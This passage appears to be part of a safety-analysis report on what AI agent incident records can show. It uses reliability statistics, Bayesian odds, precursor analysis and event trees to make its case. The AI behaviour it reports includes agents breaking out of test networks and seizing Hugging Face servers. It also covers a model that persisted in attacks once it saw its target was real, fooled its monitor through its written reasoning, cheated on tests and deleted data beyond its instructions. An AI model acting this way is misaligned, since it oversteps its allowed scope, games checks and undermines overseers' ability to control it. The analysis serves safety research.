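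Outside these two reviews, most incident counts lack a denominator. Bouke's audit, for instance, lists 22 incidents, but nobody can calculate a rate from it without knowing how many runs could have produced an incident. The counts are also incomplete. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that the OECD's incident monitor relies on published news, which the OECD itself says captures only some of the incidents that occur. No comprehensive register covers the failures that companies find in private tests.

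### Why test runs are a poor sample of ordinary use

Eurasia Review warns against treating AISI's ten runs in 122 as a failure rate for AI agents generally, and the same reasons count against treating the absence of injuries as a safety rate. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and deliberately left the internet open. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. Few customers use an agent under these conditions.

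These conditions probably make misbehaviour more common than it is in ordinary use, but the tests may understate how often misbehaviour injures somebody. A cyber test involves servers and source code, while an agent in a clinic or a factory may handle instructions that somebody's health depends on. People also use the products for far longer than testers do, and for purposes that no tester thought of. So no single correction factor could adjust the test results for both the rate of misbehaviour and the chance that it causes an injury.

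Anthropic met the same difficulty when it tried to recreate its incidents in a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or planting a booby-trapped software package, in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models did so in about a third of runs. Anthropic cautions against reading these as rates for real use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the behaviour and the company doesn't know how often such conditions arise for customers. In every harmful run, the model had also concluded, correctly, that its situation was in some way fake. Anthropic says that building tests representative of deployed behaviour is an open research problem.

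### Proving that failures are very rare

Engineers who build aircraft controls have long faced these limits. They have traditionally required life-critical systems to have a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion over a mission of one to ten hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to show this by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours fails on average once in ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would reduce the average wait for a first failure to about 114 years.

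Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. In one, developers fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one program, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to run several programs written by separate teams and use the majority result. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two should hardly ever fail together. But if they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a tester who watched the system for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure, and could conclude that it was hundreds of times more reliable than it is. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which two researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more coincident errors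 than independence predicts.

AI companies also use several layers of safeguards, and the failures of these layers can be linked. After Mythos 5's attack, Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors would have caught it. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read the model's written reasoning, which repeatedly described everything as simulated. It flagged about 50 per cent when Anthropic removed that reasoning. The model and its monitor had failed for the same reason, so multiplying their separate failure rates would have given a badly misleading estimate of how often both would fail together.

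Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They found that an observer who begins with no particular opinion and watches a system run for some time without a failure should give it about an even chance of running that long again without one. By that reckoning, after 141,006 clean runs there is roughly a 50 per cent chance that the next 141,006 will also be clean. Someone with good independent reasons to trust the system can justify more confidence, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons rather than the clean record.

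Driverless cars are an easier case than AI agents, because their exposure can be measured in miles, there is a human rate to compare with, and deaths on the road are hard to overlook. AI agents so far have no such unit of exposure or human rate, and an injury that one of them caused indirectly could easily go unnoticed. Even so, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to safety* that driverless cars would need a very long record to demonstrate their reliability. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive some 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no worse. That would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing that the cars are somewhat better than people takes much more driving, and the paper's estimates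 range from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety from deaths and injuries by test driving alone before releasing the cars.

Testing is still useful, since these results concern very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli concede that testers can measure even those rates for a system that receives inputs rarely and can be run much faster than real time. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they don't try. Whether a failure rate is low enough depends on how often the system is used. At a billion runs a year, even an injury rate of one in a million runs means a thousand injuries a year.

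Kalra and Paddock's calculation also leaves out everything known about a car except its mileage. A researcher who co-wrote a later study of the problem raised this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list. He argued that nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that gave some confidence in advance, so it makes more sense to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence. Strong claims are still hard to prove, and how much the driving adds depends heavily on what one could justifiably believe beforehand.

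### The outcome and the behaviour are separate evidence

Bayes' rule makes this dependence explicit. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the system is dangerous ÷ probability of the evidence if it is safe)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds that the system is dangerous, a ratio above 1 raises them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, even if the evidence looks striking.

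The numbers in this example are assumed. Someone initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. The system then breaks out of its test environment and nobody gets hurt. A safe system would certainly have injured nobody, and a dangerous one would have injured nobody 95 per cent of the time, since most break-outs give it little chance to hurt people. The absence of injuries therefore multiplies the odds by 0.95, from 0.111 to 0.106, which lowers the probability that the system is dangerous from 10 to about 9.5 per cent.

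The same event also shows how the system behaved. Suppose that, whether or not anyone gets hurt, a dangerous system is three times as likely as a safe one to behave as this one did during the break-out, for example by carrying on after it saw that the target was real. Multiplying 0.106 by 3 gives odds of 0.317, or a belief of about 24 per cent that the system is dangerous. The behaviour raises concern much more than the lack of injuries reduces it. The two would cancel out only if a dangerous system left everyone unharmed just a third of the time.

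People who disagree about the 2026 incidents often disagree about this second ratio. The Dossier maintains that the model did exactly what the exercise told it to do. If so, a safe model would have done the same, the ratio is close to 1, and the incident is evidence about the contractor. In July Anthropic leaned towards a similar reading, calling its cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, but it later changed its mind. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 transcript and made it clearer that the environment was not a simulation, the model generally kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A misconfigured connection explains how the model reached the internet but not why it persisted, so the ratio for Mythos 5 seems to be above 1, though nobody knows by how much.

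A single good decision in a transcript, like a single harmless outcome, shows only one of the things the model might have done. In July Anthropic took some encouragement from the research model that stopped once it recognised a real target. The later assessment reran that moment many times, and the model backed off in only about 5.5 per cent of the reruns, so the original stop may have been luck.

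Harmless outcomes can add up, though. If the same system went through 20 independent break-outs of this kind and never hurt anyone, the outcomes alone would lower the belief from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent, because 0.95 to the power of 20 is about 0.36. This is the best case for people who find the record reassuring, and it requires that each event gave a dangerous system a fresh chance to do harm.

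### When a clean record is strong evidence

A long record without injuries can justify a lot of confidence under four conditions. The system must have been used enough that, at the injury rate one wants to rule out, injuries would probably have occurred. It must stay much the same, which AI models seldom do for long. There must have been real opportunities for harm, and somebody must be able to notice harm if it occurs. An industrial controller that has run unchanged beside workers for decades, in a country where employers report injuries, meets all four conditions fairly well.

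Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts shows how much weaker the evidence becomes when only the first condition holds. Carelessly applying the rule of three would give an upper bound of about six injuries per billion transcripts. But the transcripts came from several models and covered many kinds of record, including training environments and the logs of subordinate agents. Many of these agents worked on simulated websites or had no contact with the outside world. A model also did the closer reading, which calls for some caution because Mythos 5's reasoning had misled another monitor. The scan is decent evidence that Anthropic has found its worst intrusions of this type, but it doesn't support an upper bound on injuries anywhere near as low as six in a billion.

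The clean record rules out frequent injuries from cyber tests. If agents like these had injured someone in one test run out of a hundred, developers would almost certainly have found out by now. Anyone who expected frequent injuries was wrong, but few of the people who worry about advanced AI expected them. The rates that concern them are too low for this record to exclude.

### Records that nobody could observe

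Anyone who examines the historical record will find no human extinction in it, because extinction would leave no one to examine it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named this effect in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), where "anthropic" refers to the conditions needed for observers to exist. They argued that people who use the historical record to estimate the risk of events such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby stellar explosions will underestimate it.

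An example with invented numbers illustrates their model. Each of 100 planets has a 50 per cent chance of a great catastrophe in its past, and observers survive such a catastrophe one time in ten. On average, 50 planets escape catastrophe, and 5 suffer one but still have observers today. Of the 55 planets with observers, only 5, or about 9 per cent, have a catastrophe on record. An observer who took that frequency for the risk would underestimate it by a factor of more than five. That factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero.

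The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that some histories are unobservable, but denies that this biases our estimates in the way that studying only the survivors of a disease would. Roughly, he argues that our survival is part of the evidence, and survival is less likely in a dangerous world. About 50 of the 100 dangerous planets end up with observers and a clean record. Among 100 safer planets, where the chance of catastrophe is only 1 per cent, 99 do. A clean record therefore favours the safer kind by about two to one, just as it would if no catastrophe ever killed the observers. The shadow appears only for people who take their survival as given. They learn almost nothing from a clean record, because they consider only surviving planets, and 91 per cent of the dangerous survivors have clean records, compared with 99.9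 per cent of the safer ones.

Thomas's position looks stronger to the extent that we could have failed to exist and have learned that we do, but philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. The dispute hardly matters for injuries, because an AI incident that killed one person, or a thousand, would leave plenty of people to report it. The anthropic shadow therefore doesn't explain why nobody has reported an injury from the incidents of 2026. The dispute does matter for the broader argument that AI hasn't destroyed us yet. Our survival is almost no evidence of safety if Ćirković and his colleagues are right. If Thomas is right, it counts as ordinary evidence, which is weak for so short a period. Three years without a catastrophe, treated as three independent trials, give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 63 per cent on the annual probability of one.

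## Why nothing worse happened: ability, propensity, barriers and chance

A count of clean runs treats every harmless outcome alike, although investigators often know a good deal about why a particular run ended as it did. When an AI agent misbehaves and nobody gets hurt, there are four possible explanations:

- The agent couldn't have done anything worse.
- It could have, but didn't try.
- It tried, and a barrier stopped it. A barrier is anything that keeps an attempted action from causing harm, such as network isolation, a permission or a human check.
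- Nothing stopped it, and by luck nobody was in harm's way.

The four explanations support different forecasts. Inability protects people only until a developer builds a more capable model, which usually takes months. Low propensity, meaning that a system seldom tries to act outside its limits even when it has the chance, is the most reassuring of the four because it can hold wherever people use the model. A barrier protects only the places that have it, and only against the kinds of attempts it can stop. Luck gives no reason for optimism, since the same event could end differently next time.

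In most incidents, some mixture of ability, propensity, barriers and chance explains why nothing worse happened. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents took full control of at least one production machine, so a lack of ability explains little. As far as anyone knows, none of them tried to hurt a person, since they wanted information about a scorer. Hugging Face eventually cut them off. The company also stores models and datasets rather than running hospital equipment, and nobody had chosen it as the target to keep people safe.

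### Attempts and effects

Bouke separates what an agent attempts from what its surroundings allow with a short formula:

e = a × b

Here a is the probability that an agent attempts something outside its approved scope at a given step, and b is the probability that such an attempt takes effect. Both are conditional on the run still going and on everything that has happened in it so far, so the probability of an out-of-scope effect at that step, e, is exactly a × b.

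Suppose an agent attempts an out-of-scope action in 4 per cent of 10,000 steps, and half of the attempts take effect. The operator can either switch to a model that makes half as many attempts or build a barrier that lets half as many through.

| Situation | a | b | Attempts | Effects | Effects if every barrier fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4% | 50% | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Safer model | 2% | 50% | 200 | 100 | 200 |
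| Better barrier | 4% | 25% | 400 | 100 | 400 |

Either remedy cuts the number of effects from 200 to 100, so an incident count would not distinguish them. Which one protects better later depends on whether the environment or the model changes. If somebody leaves a connection open and every attempt succeeds, the safer model causes 200 effects and the original model 400. If the operator instead installs a new model that makes attempts in 8 per cent of steps, the better barrier limits the effects to 200, while the old barrier would have let through 400.

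Bouke warns against treating a simply as a property of the model and b as a property of its environment. Agents may attempt more when the available tools encourage it, and a blocked attempt can change what they try next. The value of b also depends on which attempt the agent chooses, so a more skilled agent can raise b even if the barriers stay the same. Propensity therefore mainly affects a, while ability, barriers and some of the luck affect b.

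An injury also requires the effect to reach a person, which the formula leaves out. In 20 of the 22 incidents Bouke audited, the environment let an out-of-scope effect through, so barriers at that point can't be the main reason nobody got hurt in those cases. The audit doesn't show how often barriers hold in general, because blocked attempts rarely become public incidents.

Agents usually get many attempts, so how readily they give up matters. Suppose an agent is given an impossible task and nothing outside interrupts it. At each step it causes an out-of-scope effect with probability e, gives up with probability g, or continues. If these probabilities stay constant, the chance that it causes an effect before giving up is e/(e + g). When both are 2 per cent, that chance is one half, and halving e lowers it only to a third. If the agent never gives up, an effect becomes certain in the long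 run, however small e is.

OpenAI reported that its agents rarely gave up in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. It also reported that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from the 22 per cent of tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. From these percentages, Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

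### The dispute over misconfiguration

People who blame the test environments place the fault in b. They can point to 19 of Bouke's 22 incidents, in which an environment that was supposed to be isolated had an open route out. Some of these cases also involved an exposed credential or a target that shared its identity with a real company. The Dossier, for example, held the contractor responsible for Anthropic's cases. On this view, the agents used routes that people had carelessly left open, and the remedy is to close them.

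Others reply that closing the routes would have prevented the damage but left the behaviour in place. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that the attack was outside their task, and Mythos 5 generally persisted in Anthropic's reruns despite signs that its target was real. People who hold this view treat such conduct as evidence about the models' propensities.

Reducing either factor to zero would have prevented the incident, because e is their product. Each side can therefore correctly say that fixing its own factor would have been enough, but that doesn't show which factor will matter next time.

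The developers' accounts support different answers. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that OpenAI's preliminary account described models looking for information that would let them cheat on a test. Anthropic described models that treated real systems as part of an exercise after being told they were offline. An agent that believes a false statement from its operator gives weaker evidence of a high propensity, at least until it has good reason to doubt the statement. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* also says that research on deception and power-seeking in AI suggests mechanisms worth testing, but doesn't establish that any of them caused these incidents.

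Incident reports can't settle the matter because they describe successful attempts and don't count failed ones. Comparing several models in the same faulty environment would give better evidence, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests come close to that. Mythos 5 accounted for about a third of the runs but nine of the ten that went out of bounds. If the model made no difference, we would expect three or four. The runs weren't independent, and Mythos 5 may have been more able than the other models rather than more willing, but misconfiguration alone still doesn't explain these numbers well.

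### Experiments that vary one factor at a time

Researchers can separate a and b more cleanly in a simulation, where they control what the environment allows. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models jobs such as sorting a mailbox or migrating a dataset. The models were gpt-5.6-luna, minimax-m2.7, hy4-preview, deepseek-v4-flash and glm-5.3-flash. Every job had a permitted way to finish. The researchers varied how urgent the job was, whether a forbidden action was technically possible, and whether the agent could still see its limits. They hid the limits by replacing the agent's earlier history with a summary of its progress that left out what it must not do.

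In 1,200 runs, the design guaranteed that no agent could cross a limit when the forbidden action was impossible. When it was possible, agents crossed a limit in 9.33 per cent of runs with the limits visible and in 55 per cent with the limits missing. Urgency had a much smaller effect.

The team then tried ten other jobs, each urgent and with a forbidden action available. Without the limits, agents went out of bounds in 62 per cent of 250 runs. With the limits restored, they did so in none of 250. The environment let every forbidden action through in both conditions, so b stayed fixed and only a changed. But the researchers changed a by editing the text the model could see, without retraining it. A low propensity measured with the rules in view may therefore not last through a long job in which software condenses the history. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security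 Events*, describe a similar case outside the laboratory, in which an assistant called OpenClaw condensed its history, lost the user's instruction to only suggest deletions, and deleted more than 200 emails.

This result doesn't clearly support either side of the misconfiguration dispute. The fault was in the software around the model, where engineers can repair it, but it changed what the agents attempted. The result also doesn't explain the attack on Hugging Face well, because the agents that recognised the attack as out of scope were still aware of the limit.

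Letting a model give up on a task can also reduce misbehaviour. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered programming tasks so that the automatic tests contradicted the written specification. They told eight models to follow the specification, so a model could pass the tests only by cheating. On one set of tasks based on real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time. When it could flag the task for a human and stop, the rate fell to 9 per cent. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49 to 12 per cent, but the option had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

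Bouke interprets GPT-5's fall as consistent with a rise in g, the chance of giving up, but notes that the option may also have changed how often the model attempted to cheat. Zhong and colleagues also hid the tests from the models, which lowered b and brought successful cheating close to zero, but made the models worse at ordinary tasks. The models are more than a year old, so the size of these effects may have changed. A similar option would plausibly have helped the OpenAI agents stuck on impossible tasks, though the result for Claude Opus 4.1 shows that it doesn't work equally well for every model.

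Some agents stop without being offered such an option, as Gemini and an Anthropic research model did once they recognised that their targets lay outside the test. These cases are evidence of some restraint, but that restraint depended on the agents noticing their mistake, and Anthropic's model rarely stopped when the company reran its decision. A faulty set-up kept an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 from giving up, so, as Bouke points out, the record of outcomes makes the model look less willing to stop than it was.

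Barriers can make a model look safer than it is. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B in a simulated bank whose rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting larger payments to get around the cap. Without tools, Llama 3.1 broke no rules in its written responses. With tools, and in tasks that required some arithmetic first, it attempted a forbidden transfer in 82 per cent of cases when the bank blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41 per cent of cases when the bank let them through.

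The figures 41 and 82 come from separate conditions, although Bouke treats them as coming from the same runs. The agents could behave differently in each condition, so dividing 41 by 82 doesn't show that b was one half. In one example, the agent tried to send $2,000 at once in the bank that blocked forbidden transfers, but split the sum into two payments in the bank that allowed them. The study is still good evidence that a count of completed violations can miss many attempts. Another evaluation that Bouke cites reports attempts and completed actions from the same runs. A model attempted a forbidden action in 23 of 25 runs and carried it out in only 3, so a count based on outcomes alone would record 22 runs without a violation.

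### Rebuilding the incidents

A direct way to test whether a reported fault caused an incident is to rebuild the incident with and without the fault. Wang and colleagues did this offline for 96 reported incidents, in a system they call ROGUE-AI. One reconstruction is of the deletion of a live database in July 2025, when an agent from the coding company Replit was working on a program that shared the database. Current models wiped the live records in about half the sessions. When the researchers gave the program's tests a temporary database instead, the records stayed intact in all 15 sessions.

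The team built 108 such tests and reproduced the reported harm in 96 of them (89 per cent), counting a test as reproduced if even one session caused harm. Only 57 were reproduced in the main runs, which used five current models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two versions of GPT-5.6, luna and sol). The other 39 needed an older or weaker model, such as Llama-3.1-8B or GPT-4.1-mini, or a revised test. The five current models caused harm in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions with the reported fault, depending on the model, and in at most 1 per cent of sessions without it.

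Differences between the tests explained 75 per cent of the variation in harm rates, and differences between the models only 2 per cent. A test's environment determines both what damage an action can do and whether an agent has a reason to take it, so this result doesn't single out b.

The researchers went back to the first harmful step in 208 sessions and let the same model choose again after small changes to what it could see. In 53 sessions, a warning at least halved the harm, so the agent had apparently never seen the hazard. In 42, the agent had seen the hazard and acted anyway, and no change made much difference. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 37 of those 42, so better information would often not have been enough to prevent harm by these two models.

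Most of the rebuilt incidents involved either an attacker or an ordinary job that went wrong, so they are weaker evidence about agents that break out of tests. Three of the 12 incidents that the team never reproduced were break-outs from tests, and no model took the decisive step in the attempts to rebuild them. The researchers rebuilt only the beginning of the Hugging Face incident. They ran 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents and gave half of them a task that they couldn't finish without a missing key. Of the 35 stuck agents, 11 posted requests for help when the configuration listed a shared message board, but no agent posted when it listed a read-only service instead. In another run, 39 of 50 stuck agents posted despite a rule against messaging other agents, although the instructions also mentioned scoring, which the incident reports don't.

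No agent got its key, because none of the agents that held the keys opened the board. The stuck agents had done everything they could to get help, and the runs ended harmlessly only because nobody replied. A count of outcomes would list these runs as harmless and leave out the agents' attempts.

The same project shows why a barrier that has held so far may not hold next time. Checks on the agents' tools, such as lists of permitted sites and caps on spending, kept harm to about 4 per cent of sessions across the five models. The researchers then changed the form of the harmful action, for example by moving protected data to an address that the check didn't list. On this smaller set of tests, harm rose to about 28 per cent of sessions. The result shows that some of the checks depended on the action taking the expected form. It doesn't show that the agents would have found the variations alone,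 because the researchers designed them.

### How nuclear regulators assess a near miss

Engineers have a systematic way to judge how close a harmless event came to disaster. They call an event a precursor if it completes part of a known path to a serious accident. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to analyse precursors. A review committee had recommended such analysis the year before.

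The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. When something triggers a reactor shutdown, analysts set the probability of that event to 1. They mark the equipment that failed as failed in a computer model of the plant. They then calculate the probability that the remaining barriers would also fail and the core would be damaged, which is called the conditional core damage probability. For each path to damage, they multiply the probabilities of the failures still needed, each given the ones before it, and then combine the paths. They also account for what the operators could still do to recover. The plant's owner gets 30 days to review the result.

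If equipment was out of action but nothing triggered a shutdown, the analysts calculate how much the outage raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. They also look for overlapping outages. A backup generator that fails its monthly test may have been useless for the whole month, which matters more if another generator was down for maintenance then. In general, an event counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

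Two events from the late 1970s show why the remaining barriers matter more than the outcome. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio lost the flow of water that carried heat away from its steam generators. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, but a missing relay in its control circuit left it stuck open, so the reactor lost cooling water. The NRC recorded pressure falling from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes. In the NRC's later analysis of the stuck valve, severe damage required the operators to also leave open a second valve that could block the leak, but they closed it. The reactor was also running at only about 9 per cent of its power, so it produced relatively little heat.

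The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979 began almost identically, according to the introduction to Derivan's *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an account by the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel led the operators to believe that the relief valve had closed, but it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. According to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a page by a local campaign group, more than a third of the cooling system's capacity escaped in the first 100 minutes. The group argues that the accident would have stayed minor if the operators had closed the backup valve or left the emergency pumps running. Operators at Davis-Besse had also cut off the emergency water too early, but at Three Mile Island part of the core melted.

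A simple calculation with assumed numbers suggests that the Davis-Besse incident was more dangerous than its outcome implied. If operators in that situation would overlook the open valve one time in 20, and would also leave the emergency pumps off in half of those cases, the chance of core damage is one in 40. That is 25 times the threshold for a significant precursor. In June 1985 the same plant lost its main water supply, an operator mistakenly cut off the emergency supply, and a relief valve again failed to close properly. The operators recovered, and the NRC put the conditional probability of core damage at about one in 100, which is of a similar order.

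Hindsight makes the link between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island look clearer than it was. The programme's first study examined 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. It identified 169 precursors, and only Three Mile Island ended in a meltdown. Precursor analysis therefore doesn't predict which event will recur with a worse ending, but regulators can use it to see which harmless events deserve the most attention. A simple count wouldn't show them this. In 1975, for example, a single fire at the Browns Ferry plant accounted for 93 per cent of the year's combined conditional probabilities in the NRC's figures.

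### An event tree for the Hugging Face intrusion

Nobody has published a comparable calculation for the attack on Hugging Face, but an event tree can give a rough one. It starts from what happened and branches at each barrier that remained. The serious outcome here is that agents alter a public model or piece of software and somebody who uses it gets hurt. All the probabilities are assumed, and the last column gives their product along each path.

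```
FAILED, so taken as given:
  isolation of the test network
  OpenAI's response to its early alarms
  restraint of about 700 agents
  Hugging Face's outer defences

Agents control production servers
|
+-- 0.90  no agent tries to alter public files       0.90000
|
+-- 0.10  an agent tries
    |
    +-- 0.70  Hugging Face cuts it off in time       0.07000
    |
    +-- 0.30  Hugging Face is too late
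        |
        +-- 0.80  a check catches the change         0.02400
        |
        +-- 0.20  users receive the altered file
            |
            +-- 0.99  nobody gets hurt               0.00594
            |
            +-- 0.01  somebody gets hurt             0.00006
```

On these assumptions, altered files reach users six times in a thousand, and somebody gets hurt six times in 100,000. The incident tested the barriers in the lower part of the tree to very different degrees. Hugging Face cut the agents off, but only after they had spent days in its systems. The checks on changes were partly tested once, when an agent proposed an altered version of private code and the proposal was closed before it reached a product. The checks on public files and the protections on users' own systems were never tested, because Hugging Face found no tampering with anything it offers to the public.

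Propensity, the first branch, is especially hard to estimate. The agents had little reason to alter public models, since that wouldn't have told them how the scorer worked, so 10 per cent may be far too high for them. It may be far too low for agents that could use altered software to complete their task. If both this figure and the chance that the checks fail rise to 50 per cent, altered files reach users 7.5 per cent of the time, more than 12 times as often as before.

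The tree may also understate how often barriers fail together. An agent with stolen credentials might both avoid being cut off and make its changes look legitimate. If the checks fail 80 per cent of the time instead of 20 when Hugging Face acts too late, and the tree's other numbers stay the same, altered files reach users four times as often.

### Why the numbers are weaker for AI

Reactor analysts have thousands of event reports that plants must submit by law. They also have a model of each plant, whose equipment stays much the same for years. They agree on what they are trying to prevent, since core damage is a physical state. Even so, the method has had serious gaps. The NRC added earthquakes to all its plant models only in 2017 and high winds in 2020. As of 2024, despite the fire at Browns Ferry, most of the models still left out fires or floods inside the plant, so analysts had to assess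 those separately.

AI lacks most of these foundations. Developers replace their models every few months, and many companies have never measured how often their barriers stop an agent. There is also no agreed equivalent of core damage. The end point in the tree above is only one choice, and a tree that ended with a stolen model or a disabled hospital would need different branches.

Agents also differ from valves in a way that better data wouldn't fix. A blocked agent can try a different route and pass what it has learned to other agents, as those at OpenAI did. The chance that one barrier fails then depends on what happened at the previous one, and a probability measured against one model may be wrong for the next. Reactor analysts also have to deal with linked failures and with operators who react to events, but the equipment they model doesn't pursue a goal.

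Some of the missing numbers would be fairly easy to collect. Testers can run an agent against a barrier many times and record how often it tries to cross, how often the barrier holds and how often the agent gives up. Few testers do this now. Of the 102 agent evaluations that Bouke examined, only 23 distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, and only 11 of those kept a scored record of the difference.

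## Whether frequent small failures predict rare large ones

Precursor analysts judge harmless events one at a time, but most safety managers have relied on the simpler idea that a site with many small failures is heading for a large one. If they are right, near misses are a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before serious harm occurs, unlike an injury count, which records harm already done. Both sides of the argument about AI incidents use this idea. Kapoor and Narayanan expect small failures to come before large ones and leave time to act, while Hobbhahn takes small failures as a sign that developers won't contain a larger failure. Researchers have tested the idea in factories, mines and airlines, and it holds only under a condition that people who cite it tend to leave out.

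### Heinrich's ratio and Bird's

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated in a 1931 textbook on industrial accidents that out of every 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause a minor injury and 1 causes a major one. Safety trainers draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich concluded that minor injuries offered the most valuable clues to the causes of accidents, and many of his readers went further. They reasoned that if the proportions are fixed and accidents of every severity have the same causes, a factory that halves its accidents also halves its major injuries, so managers can prevent the worst accidents by attending to slips and cuts.

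The top of Heinrich's triangle included much less serious injuries than later users assumed. Manuele (2011) points out in *Reviewing Heinrich* that Heinrich counted a case as "major" if an employer reported it to an insurer or to the state compensation office, which included nearly every injury that needed more than first aid. Manuele describes a safety director who thought his company's one death and 30 injuries that kept people off work confirmed the ratio, but all 31 cases were "major" by Heinrich's definition.

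Frank Bird, who also worked for an insurer, published a second ratio in 1969 based on far more data. He analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies. For each serious injury he found about 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 incidents with no injury or damage. The figure of 600 came from some 4,000 hours of interviews with workers, not from the accident reports. Interviewers asked about events that could have caused harm, so the figure depends on what workers remembered and what they thought could have gone wrong.

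### The evidence against a fixed ratio

Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his records have disappeared. Manuele compared the four editions of the book and found that they describe the 330 accidents differently. The first edition said they all had the same cause. The second dropped that claim and called them similar, and the third added that they involved the same person. Only the fourth edition, 28 years after the first, gave the size of the study, as "over 5,000 cases". At Heinrich's ratio, more than 4,500 of those cases would be accidents that hurt nobody, and companies rarely kept files on such accidents. Manuele doubts that the database ever existed.

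He also gives the example of a construction worker who rides a hoist to the tenth floor and steps backwards into an unguarded opening. If the ratio were universal, the worker would have ten chances in eleven of escaping unhurt.

Insurance data show that minor and serious injuries need not decline at the same rate. American claims for workplace injuries became less frequent between 1999 and 2003, but according to figures Manuele cites, claims of $10,000 to $50,000 fell by about a third as much as claims under $2,000, and claims above $50,000 by about a fifth as much. Cost is only a rough measure of severity, and the large claims did fall, so these figures are evidence against a proportional link between minor and serious injuries but don't show that the two are unrelated.

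Studies disagree about whether minor and severe accidents have the same causes. In its review of earlier work, *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) cites Saloniemi and Oksanen's study of Finnish construction for the finding that accidents of different severity have distinct causes, and Wright and van der Schaaf's study of British railways for the finding that the causes are consistent. Both studies could well be right about their own industry.

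### The low injury rate at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a 170-foot tower that separates hydrocarbons. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out. One instrument wrongly showed the level falling, and a separate high-level alarm never sounded. The tower overfilled, its relief valves opened, and the liquid flowed into a drum with a stack open to the air. Liquid shot out of the stack and the vapour ignited. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15, all of them contractors in or near temporary office trailers close by.

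A low rate of personal injuries had reassured BP's managers. In 2007 the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, concluded that the rate had been a misleading measure of the danger. A separate panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety at its American refineries.

Engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns the hazards of doing a job, such as falls, cuts and strained backs. These accidents are frequent and usually hurt one person, and handrails, gloves and training help to prevent them. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials and energy under control. Failures are rare but can kill many people at once, and level gauges, alarms, relief valves and sound pipes guard against them. Because the safeguards differ, a refinery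 can get better at preventing falls and cuts for years while its level gauges deteriorate.

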